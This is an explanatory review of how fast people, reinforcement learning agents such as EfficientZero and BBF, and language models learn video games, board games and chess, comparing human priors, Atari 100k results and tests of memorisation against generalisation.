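Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed at learning a game depends on prior knowledge. They built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They also made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same layout, goal and shortest route. Each version kept players from using some of the knowledge they normally rely on.

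A new group of 120 people played each version, and nobody played twice. The players received no explanation of the goal and had up to 30 minutes to finish. Touching the monster, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom counted as a death and sent them back to the start.

| Knowledge hidden | How the version hid it | Minutes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| How to climb a ladder | Climbing requires pressing left and right in turn | 3.6 | 6 |
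| What objects mean | Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What surfaces allow | Empty space looks much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What objects mean, with false clues | Coins and ice cream replace the dangers, and fire replaces the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| That similar things behave alike | Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look the same | 7.6 | 14.8 |
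| Which things are objects | Coloured blocks cover every platform, and most of them do nothing | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual knowledge above | Several of these changes together | 20 | 40 |

Two other versions kept the objects recognizable. One turned the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, and the other reversed the arrow keys. Each took people about three minutes.

Players used their prior knowledge to choose a route. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, because nothing on the screen suggested that one block would open the other.

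Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior knowledge is the most general. They rank first the idea that distinct things are worth investigating, and second the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what particular objects mean and knowing what actions surfaces allow tie for third, ahead of knowing how to climb a ladder. Infants acquire such knowledge in roughly the same order. At two months they expect an object to move as a single connected whole, and between three and five months they start to group things by similarity. They don't recognize individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months, and at about 18 months they can tell the difference between a cliff and a step they can walk down.

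The ranking is less certain than it looks, because some versions of the game hid two things at once. The version that hid which things are objects also hid what they mean. Players took 4.3 minutes when only meaning was hidden and 7.7 when both were, so being able to spot objects accounts for only the 3.4-minute difference. The same subtraction gives 2.9 minutes for similarity. Hiding what surfaces allow also added 2.9 minutes, and hiding what objects mean added 2.5. Spotting objects still ranks first, but the differences are small, and the order might change in a game without keys or ladders.

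The results from Frostbite also seem to conflict with part of this. Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that players could see that something was there but not what it was. Players' first scores were no lower, averaging 417 points compared with 356 for the clear picture. This is probably because knowing about real birds helps little in Frostbite, where a bird can push a person around, whereas keys and doors work in games much as they do in life. The blurred game also left the water, the ice and the igloo recognizable. Together, the two experiments suggest that people benefit from seeing separate objects, and that the value of knowing what those objects are depends on whether the game follows ordinary expectations.

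Prior knowledge can even be a handicap. Dubey and colleagues had 30 people play another small game, which showed a robot and a princess and had extra rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### The agent that did not notice

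Masking might have slowed people down just by making the picture more confusing. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions, since it had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders for masking to remove. The main game was too hard for the agents of the time, so they used a smaller one. A standard agent still did not come close to finishing it in 10 million steps, so they chose one with an added internal reward for exploring.

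This agent needed about 4 million actions for the small game. It did about as well when the researchers hid what objects mean, which things are objects or what surfaces can be used for. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. So the agent did have some prior knowledge, as an assumption engineers had built into its network.

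The check supports the view that people slowed down because they could not use their prior knowledge. But it did not use the game that the 120-player groups played, and its averages cover only runs in which the agent succeeded.

### How much of the gap knowledge explains

Forty people played an early version of the small game and finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played it with meaningless textures and needed about 6,500. The agent needed 4 million, about 1,300 times as many as the first group and 600 times as many as the second. Hiding what things looked like therefore removed only a small part of the human advantage.

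The result for the main game supports the same conclusion. With all the visual knowledge hidden, people took about 20 minutes, 11 times as long as in the original. At the rate of the small game, that is roughly 60,000 actions, for a game the agents couldn't solve at all. This estimate may understate how many actions people needed, since many of them gave up before finishing, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay. Many players reported that they could solve this version only by memorizing it. Memorizing a route after a few dozen deaths is still fast learning, and it doesn't depend on prior knowledge of objects such as keys.

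But the masked players still knew a lot. They could see, they knew that things fall and what the arrow keys do, and they expected the game to have a goal. Dubey and colleagues made one more version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They had played an earlier version hundreds of times and still found this one extremely hard, but they report no measurements. Nobody can strip an adult of all prior knowledge, so experiments like this can show that prior knowledge matters but not how fast people would learn without it.

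Researchers have also tried giving human-like knowledge to a machine. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a program called EMPA that assumes a game consists of a few kinds of object, that contact between two kinds always has the same effect, and that some objects chase or flee. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured block. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level in 79 of the games, and often above it. A program with the right assumptions can therefore learn at roughly human speed in games that fit them. These games fitted very well, because EMPA looked for the rules in the same formal language that the researchers had used to write them. EMPA also needed suitable methods of exploration and planning, and it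 failed many of the games when the researchers replaced its directed exploration with random exploration or removed parts of its planning.

Lake and colleagues think that people and DQN also learn different things from the same game. They imagine asking a Frostbite player to get the lowest possible score, to finish each level at the last possible moment, or to beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them. A person who understands how the ice floes and the igloo work could attempt any of these immediately. DQN has learned only which actions lead to a high score, so it would need retraining. Knowing about birds and ice beforehand would not explain this flexibility. The flexibility would be good evidence that people get more out of their practice, but it is a conjecture that Lake and colleagues did not test.

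### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Some participants judged from the rules alone who was likely to win. The result of perfect play, which the researchers could work out for 78 of the games, accounted for 62% of the variation in people's judgements of those games. A simple model reproduced the judgements about as well as the noise in them allowed. It simulates around six games, looking one move ahead and picking moves that advance the player's own goal or block the opponent's. People may therefore have a general method that works as soon as they know the rules, although all of these games were relatives of noughts and crosses.

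When people have to discover the rules, their results vary more. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved nine of ten new video games within ten lives, while a deep reinforcement learning agent solved no levels in any of them. But one game required trying combinations of objects systematically, and 40% of players could not solve even two of its four levels. In another, which required quick planning, the median player solved none of the levels. People may look more capable in commercial games, because designers make those games intuitive for human players, as *VideoGameBench* (2025) points out.

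Measuring how much players improve after they start is a fairer way to separate learning from preparation. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model agents play three strategy games repeatedly. One was a small version of Othello, where beginners like to flip as many discs as they can and later learn that this often weakens their position. People moved fairly steadily from such short-sighted choices to better ones. The agents used methods meant to help them learn from earlier games, but their gains were erratic and often did not last.

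The human lead is smaller in *Learn2Play Bench*, whose hidden rules often contradict what players expect. In one game, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. On a scale that makes the games comparable, the best student's top score averaged 84.3 across the games, against 81.8 for the best combination of model and harness, the software through which the model plays. Averaged over all attempts, that agent led by 62.3 to 53.5. The human figures come from the best student in each game, while the agent's are averages over repeated trials, so a typical student would compare less well. People did not clearly learn better than the strongest agents under these misleading rules.

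### Whether evolution and childhood count as training

A reviewer of the paper by Lake and colleagues objected that DQN and a human player are not really solving the same task. DQN starts from nothing, while the person has spent many years meeting problems related to Frostbite. The objection has some force, because DQN's 924 hours are about two months of waking life, and a 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours. Some deep learning researchers would add evolution as an even longer period of training. On this view, people are not fast learners, because they did nearly all of their training before the experiment began.

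Lake and colleagues agree that people never start from scratch, and call this the secret of their success. They want AI researchers to find out what form this prior knowledge takes and how to give it to machines, whether by building it in or by training. In 2016 they doubted that more training alone would be enough. One program practised 13 Atari games for about 18 hours each. It then learned some new games faster, needing one or two million frames to reach a level that had previously taken four or five million. Even one million frames is more than four hours of play, and Lake and colleagues estimated informally that people needed a few minutes.

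Chollet argues that evolution cannot have given people much detailed knowledge, because natural selection adds information to the genome very slowly. It can only pass on what affects survival and reproduction, and only about features of the world that stay the same for long enough. This rules out inherited knowledge of keys and ladders. People also share most of their core knowledge with other primates.

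This limits how much knowledge people inherit, but a small amount of inherited information about how to learn could still save a vast amount of practice. However, since Chollet counts inborn ways of learning as part of intelligence, on his view evolution is the process that produced the learner. For DQN, the equivalent is researchers' work designing its network and training method, which the figure of 924 hours also leaves out. It seems reasonable to count both evolution and this design work, or neither.

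Knowledge gained in childhood is harder to set aside, since Chollet says that people acquire most of their knowledge during their lives. He proposes avoiding tests that require such knowledge. By that standard, Dubey and colleagues' original game is a poor test because it depends on knowing about keys, doors and spikes. The version with plain blocks is better, and people still finished it in 4.3 minutes.

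Even where a test draws on childhood, hours are the wrong measure, because Chollet's formula counts only information that helps with the task, and most of a childhood has nothing to do with igloos. A childhood also prepares a person for every game they will ever play, while DQN's 924 hours prepared it for one. Counting all of childhood toward a single game is therefore as misleading as ignoring it, and nobody has a good way to divide it up. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) identifies this weighing of inborn structure against earlier experience as the main difficulty in applying Chollet's measure.

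There is little direct evidence on what childhood contributes. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* describes tests in which 214 children explored unfamiliar digital toys and then answered questions about how they worked. Older children tended to answer more questions correctly, with a modest correlation of about 0.3 between age and score. This could be because childhood trains people to learn, or simply because the brain matures.

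### What this implies for language models

A language model trained on human text starts a game with prior knowledge, much as a person does after childhood. Its training text probably includes game manuals and walkthroughs, and reading a single manual raised people's first scores at Frostbite about fivefold. Anyone who excuses DQN's slowness because people had a childhood should also count this text as training when a language model learns a game quickly. Most human studies start the clock when the game begins, and anyone who uses that measure for people should use it for the model too.

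Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of the second kind in *Reason to Play*, using data from 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner, again with objects shown as plain colours. They gave the same games, described in text, to eight language models that reason in writing before they act. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while deep reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75% of the levels and the best model solved 65%. People typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route even after identifying a shorter one.

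The models had some help, because their instructions described such games in general terms and gave hints about discovering rules, and some of the games had been public for years. Still, their weights did not change while they played, so their ability to learn so quickly came from earlier training and from what they could work out during the game. This counts against the doubt that Lake and colleagues expressed in 2016. It also weakens the contrast between being well prepared and being a good learner, because preparation that helps with many unfamiliar games is hard to distinguish from an ability to learn them.

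Chollet's answer about evolution does not apply to these models. Text passes on far more than a genome can, including detailed knowledge of human games, and his formula would lower a model's score for that advantage. As with childhood, though, the reduction depends on how much of the text helps with the game in question.

Researchers have also tested language models on masked games. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) replaced the meaningful names in a text adventure with invented words, and the models inferred its hidden rules almost as well as before. They were therefore not relying much on what the words meant, although a group of seven people still did better than the strongest model. But models can still use knowledge of a game's structure when its names are removed. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models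 often recognized noughts and crosses from its rules alone. When the game was disguised more heavily, they identified it much less often but played about as well, so remembered strategies probably do not fully explain their performance.

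## Atari agents limited to two hours of play

Language models start an unfamiliar game with knowledge from human text. Some researchers instead start with a random neural network and try to reduce the practice it needs. DQN and its early successors trained on about 39 days of play for each Atari game. Since 2021, several programs have matched a human tester on average after less than two hours of play per game. These results are the best evidence against the criticism that reinforcement learning programs become skilled only through huge amounts of practice.

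### The two-hour limit

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test now known as Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. It chooses one action per step, and the software repeats that action for four frames. The resulting 400,000 frames last 111 minutes at 60 frames a second. The older training budget of 200 million frames lasts about 926 hours, 500 times as long. Some papers still use the older budget, including *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

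Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that the two-hour limit gives an agent about as much practice as DeepMind's professional tester had. Researchers have copied the tester's scores for so long that two papers from the summer of 2026 give different sources for them. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits the developers of DQN, and *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) credits a different paper, published in 2016.

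Kaiser and colleagues kept the 26 games in which their own program or Rainbow, an improved successor of DQN, did better than chance after 100,000 steps. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes them as games that need neither advanced exploration nor memory. The test therefore leaves out many of the games that are hardest to learn quickly.

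### From raw scores to a ranking

A point in one game is worth much more than a point in another, so researchers rescale the scores. Random play gets a human-normalized score of 0 and the tester gets 1:

> human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (tester − random)

BBF, an agent from 2023, averaged 370.6 points at Breakout. Random play earns 1.7 and the tester earned 30.5, so BBF's normalized score is 368.9 / 28.8, or 12.8. At Seaquest it averaged 1,232.5 points. Random play earns 68.4 there and the tester earned 42,054.7, so its normalized score is 1,164.1 / 41,986.3, or 0.03.

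Which agent ranks higher can depend on whether the 26 results are summarized by their mean or their median. A few games can dominate the mean. Breakout alone supplies more than a fifth of BBF's mean of 2.25. The median avoids this, but with 26 games it is the average of only two scores, the 13th and 14th highest. For BBF these are Bank Heist, at 0.97, and Freeway, at 0.86, so its median is 0.92. For EfficientZero, an agent from 2021, they are Pong, at 1.16, and Q\*bert, at 1.02, so its median is 1.09. EfficientZero therefore has a higher median than BBF, but its mean, 1.94, is lower.

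Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF 50 times on each game, which gave them 1,300 scores. To get the interquartile mean, they drop the lowest 325 and the highest 325 and average the rest. Blüml and colleagues also use this measure, because a few unusually good runs can inflate an ordinary mean. BBF's interquartile mean is 1.045, slightly above EfficientZero's 1.020. But the measure also leaves out the worst results, so an agent could learn nothing in a quarter of the games without lowering it.

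The scores are also uncertain because the same program can, by chance, learn well in one run and badly in the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs per game to get a stable median on this benchmark. EfficientZero's scores come from three runs per game, so it would be unwise to make much of either agent's lead.

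### Practising in a learned simulation

An agent with only two hours to play has to learn more from each step. SimPLe, built by Kaiser and colleagues, used its real play to learn a simulation of the game and did nearly all its practice there. The simulation was a neural network that predicted the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and an action.

SimPLe began by playing at random. It then went through 15 rounds of training. In each round, it trained the simulation on the frames collected so far, practised inside it by reinforcement learning, and played another 6,400 steps of the real game. By the end it had taken 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones, or about 280 hours of simulated play. Small errors in the predicted frames add up, so SimPLe practised in stretches of 50 steps, each starting from a situation from its real play.

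SimPLe reached a mean of 0.44 and a median of 0.14. It seemed to have a large advantage over programs without a simulation until other researchers retuned Rainbow for short training, which made about as much difference as the simulation had. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow each did better in 13 of the 26 games. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that a retuned Rainbow reached a median of 20% of the human level after 100,000 steps, while another version of Rainbow reached 2%.

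### Planning with a learned model

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which is based on MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero that learns to plan without being given the rules. MuZero converts the screen into a more compact set of numbers and predicts how these, rather than the whole picture, will change after each possible action. It then searches through the predictions much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves. With only 100,000 steps of play, though, MuZero's median score was 0.23.

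One weakness of MuZero was that it learned its model of the game only from signals tied to reward. A reward is a single number, and in many games it is usually zero. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next state with the state it computes from the frame that follows. Each step provides at least a few hundred numbers to learn from, even when the reward is zero. When Ye and colleagues removed this comparison, the median score fell from 1.09 to 0.34.

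EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. A Pong player who is out of position can tell that the point is lost, but not in which frame the score will change. When EfficientZero predicted the reward at each step instead, its median score was 0.55.

An agent with little experience also has to keep learning from games it played when it was still bad, and the results of those games underrate positions it could now handle well. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards from older games and estimates the rest by searching again with its current network. Without this correction, the median was 0.84.

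The full program beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. DQN had reached a similar mean (2.20) and median (0.96), but with 500 times as much play.

### Learning from the same steps again and again

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reached about the same level without planning. Like DQN, it has a network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Both programs store their play in a memory and repeatedly train on samples from it. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF updates its network eight times per step. Over 100,000 steps, BBF makes 800,000 updates, and DQN would make 25,000.

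So much training on so little data can make a network fit its first minutes of play too closely, which limits what it learns later. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore had BBF partly erase its network after every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play. BBF resets the last layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. It keeps the recorded play in memory, so the network can relearn from more play than it had before.

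After each reset, BBF also reduces the number of consecutive recorded steps whose rewards it adds up before relying on its own estimate of later rewards. The number falls from ten to three over the next 10,000 updates. Using more steps speeds up learning but makes the final estimates less accurate.

BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times as wide as in the design it came from. Size alone would not have helped, since BBF's direct predecessor got much worse as Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its network. This was probably because large networks overfit more easily. BBF also learns to predict its own future internal states, much as EfficientZero does, and its scores dropped substantially without this.

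After two hours of play on Frostbite, BBF reached 55% of the tester's score, compared with less than 3.5% for the improved DQN that Lake and colleagues discussed.

### Results since 2024

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to simulated robots and changed how it estimates the value of positions in old data. The new version ignores the rewards recorded in that data and relies entirely on searching with its latest model. It still uses recorded rewards for its newest data, and for all data early in training, when the model is too inaccurate to rely on.

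In the table, the interquartile means are those of Schwarzer and colleagues, and DQN had 926 hours of play per game instead of two.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 926 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 | – | – |
| SimPLe (2019) | 0.44 | 0.14 | – | 2 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 14 |
| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |
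| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2.43 | 1.29 | – | 15 |

The averages for EfficientZero V2 are slightly uncertain, because the individual game scores that Wang and colleagues report give a mean of about 2.7 and a median of about 1.2. EfficientZero V2 is ahead of the other agents with either pair of averages.

Progress on these averages has slowed since then. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder, and no later agent seems to have clearly passed it. Many newer agents practise in a learned simulation, as SimPLe did, but with far better results. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71 for one of them. Of two earlier agents of this type that it lists, DIAMOND has a higher mean than STORM (1.46 against 1.27) but a lower median (0.37 against 0.58). In some games the newer agents are far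 behind the older ones. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged 17 points at Breakout, compared with BBF's 371.

Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks, each with its own memory, and used the average of their estimates to train all five. To save computation, they made only two updates per step. The interquartile mean rose from 0.84 for a single BBF to 0.96 for the group, which used about eight times as much computation. A single network enlarged to roughly the same total size reached only 0.72 and used 14 times as much computation as BBF.

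### How far this answers the efficiency critique

These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always need hundreds of times as much play as people do. EfficientZero and BBF start each game with random weights and no prior experience, and match the tester on average after the same amount of practice. BBF also scored higher than beginners in the HackAtari experiments typically did at Pong, Freeway, Frostbite, Boxing, Breakout, Kangaroo and Ms. Pac-Man, though the beginners had played for half an hour at most. People can still learn faster, as novices did in the study by Tsividis and colleagues.

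The agents need less play because they use more computation. To learn from 111 minutes of play, BBF trains for about ten hours on half of a powerful graphics processor. EfficientZero takes about eight and a half hours on four graphics processors and about 512 ordinary processor cores. Chollet's formula does not count computation, and neither rereading a recording nor playing an imagined game gives the learner new information from the task, so by his definition these agents are more efficient than DQN. Using more computation to reduce play also makes sense in practice wherever experience is harder or riskier to get than computation, as with a robot that can damage itself while learning.

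The developers' familiarity with the games is a more serious problem. To find out which parts of BBF were useful, Schwarzer and colleagues trained versions without them, 15 times each on all 26 games, or about 720 hours of play per version. The developers learned from this play which parts helped, though the final networks were never trained on it.

The kind of knowledge developers put into an agent matters. Settings that help in all 26 games resemble an inborn way of learning, which Chollet counts as part of intelligence, but a setting for one game is knowledge of that game. For example, DyMoDreamer's developers made its choices far less random in Freeway to keep it from wandering, because the player scores only by crossing the whole road and random moves almost never achieve this. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in that game.

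An agent can also average at the human level while playing some games very poorly. BBF scored below the tester in 14 of the 26 games, with normalized scores of only 0.14 on Alien and 0.03 on Seaquest. On Private Eye it averaged 40.5 points and EfficientZero V2 averaged 99.8, while the tester earned 69,571. The optimality gap measures such failures by averaging how far an agent falls short of the tester, with no credit for doing better. An agent that matched the tester on every game would have a gap of 0, and random play has a gap of 1. BBF's gap is 0.34 and EfficientZero's is 0.37.

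Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, object that the tester used as the reference player is a beginner, and compare agents with world records instead. On the usual scale, the median world record is 44 times the tester's level. After its full 200 million frames, Rainbow had a median of about twice the tester's level but only 4% of the record level. Toromanoff and colleagues are right that "superhuman" is a misleading word for beating the tester. But record holders have presumably practised for far longer than two hours, and their record games lasted several hours, so the records don't show how fast people learn. A person with two hours of practice is a sensible reference for learning speed, although testing many such people would be better than testing one professional.

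### Known games and new ones

All these agents learn each game from scratch. BBF learns Pong without using anything it learned from Breakout, although both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle. Atari 100k scores each game separately, so it cannot reveal this limitation.

Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether BBF's design worked only for the games they had tuned it on. They trained it on 29 other Atari games, again for 100,000 steps each. The scores were clearly lower than on the original 26, but these games were also harder for DQN. On both sets, BBF roughly matched a DQN agent that had 500 times as much play. Most of BBF's design choices helped more on the additional games than on the original ones.

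They also tested BBF with "sticky actions", where the console has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Atari games normally respond the same way to the same sequence of actions, so Toromanoff and colleagues warn that an agent can get a high score by memorizing a sequence. Sticky actions prevent this, and they made little difference to BBF's scores.

This is good evidence that BBF's efficiency extends beyond the games its developers tuned it on. However, the additional games run on the same console and have the same kind of picture, controls and score, and reinforcement learning researchers had worked with them for years. Since BBF had two hours to practise each one, the result shows how well its training method carries over to similar games, but not how well a trained BBF network copes with a change.

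Nobody seems to have tested BBF or either version of EfficientZero on altered games like those in HackAtari. They would probably do badly on many of these games too, since even IMPALA, whose network design BBF uses, did. Two hours is also enough for an agent to learn to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong, since this wins points from the start. Planning might help EfficientZero a little, but it would plan with a model of the unaltered game.

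Learning quickly would at least shorten recovery from such failures. If someone changed a game without making it harder, BBF could retrain from scratch and reach its old level in about two hours of play, whereas DQN would need weeks. A trial closer to Chollet's test would have an already trained BBF continue learning on the changed game. If it still needed two hours to recover, its training on the original game would not have helped.

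Agents in Atari 100k have a running score to learn from. In some unfamiliar games, the player has to work out the goal before anything on the screen indicates success. Atari 100k provides little evidence about this ability, because Kaiser and colleagues selected games in which an agent could make progress within two hours.

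## Language models playing games they were not trained to master

BBF must be trained separately for each Atari game, and AlphaZero for each board game. One large language model can play chess, Pokémon and a card game without retraining. But its training text includes guides to most such games and records of people playing them, which count as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula.

A language model playing a game may be using what it has learned about planning, maps and rules in general, which it could also apply to other games. Or it may recognize a well-known game and repeat what people have written about it. Most play probably involves some of each. To estimate how much is recall, an experimenter can change a game so that it is about as hard as before but existing guides and recorded games no longer apply.

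### Chess ratings since 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. People found that, given the first moves of a chess game, it could play on at about the level of a club player. It was an exception for a long time, and *Apparently, LLMs are really bad at playing chess* (Çıtak, 2024) reported on a retest in which it was still the only strong player among the models.

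The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has models play each other and chess programs of known strength. Each model receives the position and the moves so far. It gets a second try after an illegal move, and another illegal move loses the game. These are some of the ratings from late 2026:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
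| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
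| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | Nov 2025 | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | Nov 2025 | 487 | 373 to 600 | 59 | 96.1% |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | – | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The ratings use the scale of the online chess server Lichess, where ratings run higher than in tournaments. The website estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon would have a tournament rating of about 2130 and GPT-6 Astra about 1760. Both would be good club players, but a grandmaster needs 2500, and chess programs are far stronger still. The oddest entry in the ranking is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which no model released in the next two years overtook. The first to do so was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

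Willison (2024) suspected that training data explained why only OpenAI's models had played chess well. OpenAI had disclosed in a 2023 paper that GPT-4's training text included records of chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. This supports the view that early chess skill came from recorded games. But the data cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 loses some games by making illegal moves and is rated below a player that picks legal moves at random. Later training as a conversational assistant may have made its chess knowledge harder to use.

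Newer models play much better when they can reason in writing before each move. GPT-5.1 gains more than 900 points this way. This reasoning has a similar purpose to AlphaZero's search, and it would not obviously be necessary for recall alone.

Ratings also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's o3 is rated 1334 on the website, but *LLM Chess* (2025) put it at 758 with low reasoning effort. Of more than 50 models in that study, only the strongest reasoning models could reliably beat a player that moved at random, even though all of them could ask for a list of legal moves. Some failures have little to do with chess. In one mode of *ChessArena* (2025), the software could not read 51% of o3's answers because they were in the wrong format, while only 1.6% were illegal moves. All the language models there ranked below Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs rated around 1100.

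In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings in Google's public tournament for AI models. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, these models, much like people, rely on pattern recognition and intuition rather than brute-force calculation, and their written reasoning refers to king safety and pawn structure. This description fits both explanations, since a model could have learned the patterns and the vocabulary from chess books.

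New positions are a better check. The research group Epoch AI used a chess engine to generate the 100 positions in *Chess Puzzles* (2025), each with a single best move. The games began with six random moves by each side, so nobody could have published the solutions. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five people rated between 1700 and 2400 scored from 40% to 75% on 20 puzzles each, which were slightly harder than the full set. The models were worse than good amateurs at positions without published solutions, though the strongest chess models in the table came out later.

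### Chess from an altered starting position

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank, which makes memorized openings useless but leaves nearly all the rules unchanged. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a Chess960 arrangement in which knights and bishops trade places. They showed each model 400 short openings and asked whether all the moves were legal. Half the openings contained only legal moves, so guessing would score 50%.

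When it could reason step by step, GPT-4 judged 87.8% of the openings correctly from the normal starting position and 53.6% from the altered one. It was right every time Wu and colleagues asked where the knights and bishops stood, so it had understood the change but could hardly apply it. Someone who knows how a knight moves could use the same rules on the altered board with a little more care.

Wu and colleagues also altered the card game SET, in which players look for three cards that are all the same or all different in each of four attributes. In the altered game, two cards had to share a number and the third had to differ. Given two cards of a set, GPT-4 found the third in 100% of cases under the normal rule and 61% under the altered one. This drop was slightly larger than in chess, but GPT-4 still did far better than guessing among the ten other cards. It therefore had some ability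 to work with a new rule, but this depended on step-by-step reasoning, without which it found the third card in only 21% of cases under the altered rule.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Chess960 comparison with the language models of 2026. In a related experiment, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, only on chess. The network reached a rating of 2054 in fast games of standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. A player rated 515 points below an opponent would score about 5% against them. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is far larger than the 50 or so points that forum users reported for Leela Chess Zero. The authors attribute the drop to positions too unlike those in training.

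### Positions from familiar to nearly impossible

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made the best later test of recall. They had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated from the positions themselves how likely a model was to have seen something similar. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

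- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by masters.
- Scrambled positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and did not occur in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on arbitrary squares. Most could never arise in a sensible game.

Each model had to suggest one move. The chess engine Stockfish then measured, in pawns, how much the move worsened the player's position, up to a maximum of ten. An illegal move counted as ten. The table shows two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

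| | Familiar | Scrambled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss in pawns | 0.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss in pawns | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. Random positions may be harder to play well, but a bishop moves diagonally in all of them, so a player who has learned the rules should not break them more often in strange positions. The models did, which is good evidence that their grasp of the rules depended on familiar positions, at least when they answered almost at once.

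The size of the effect is less certain, because nearly half of the Claude answers that the researchers counted as illegal were not correctly written moves. They report that the pattern held when they checked each move in a second notation. Leela Chess Zero made no illegal moves in any position, but this doesn't show learning, because its software generates only legal moves.

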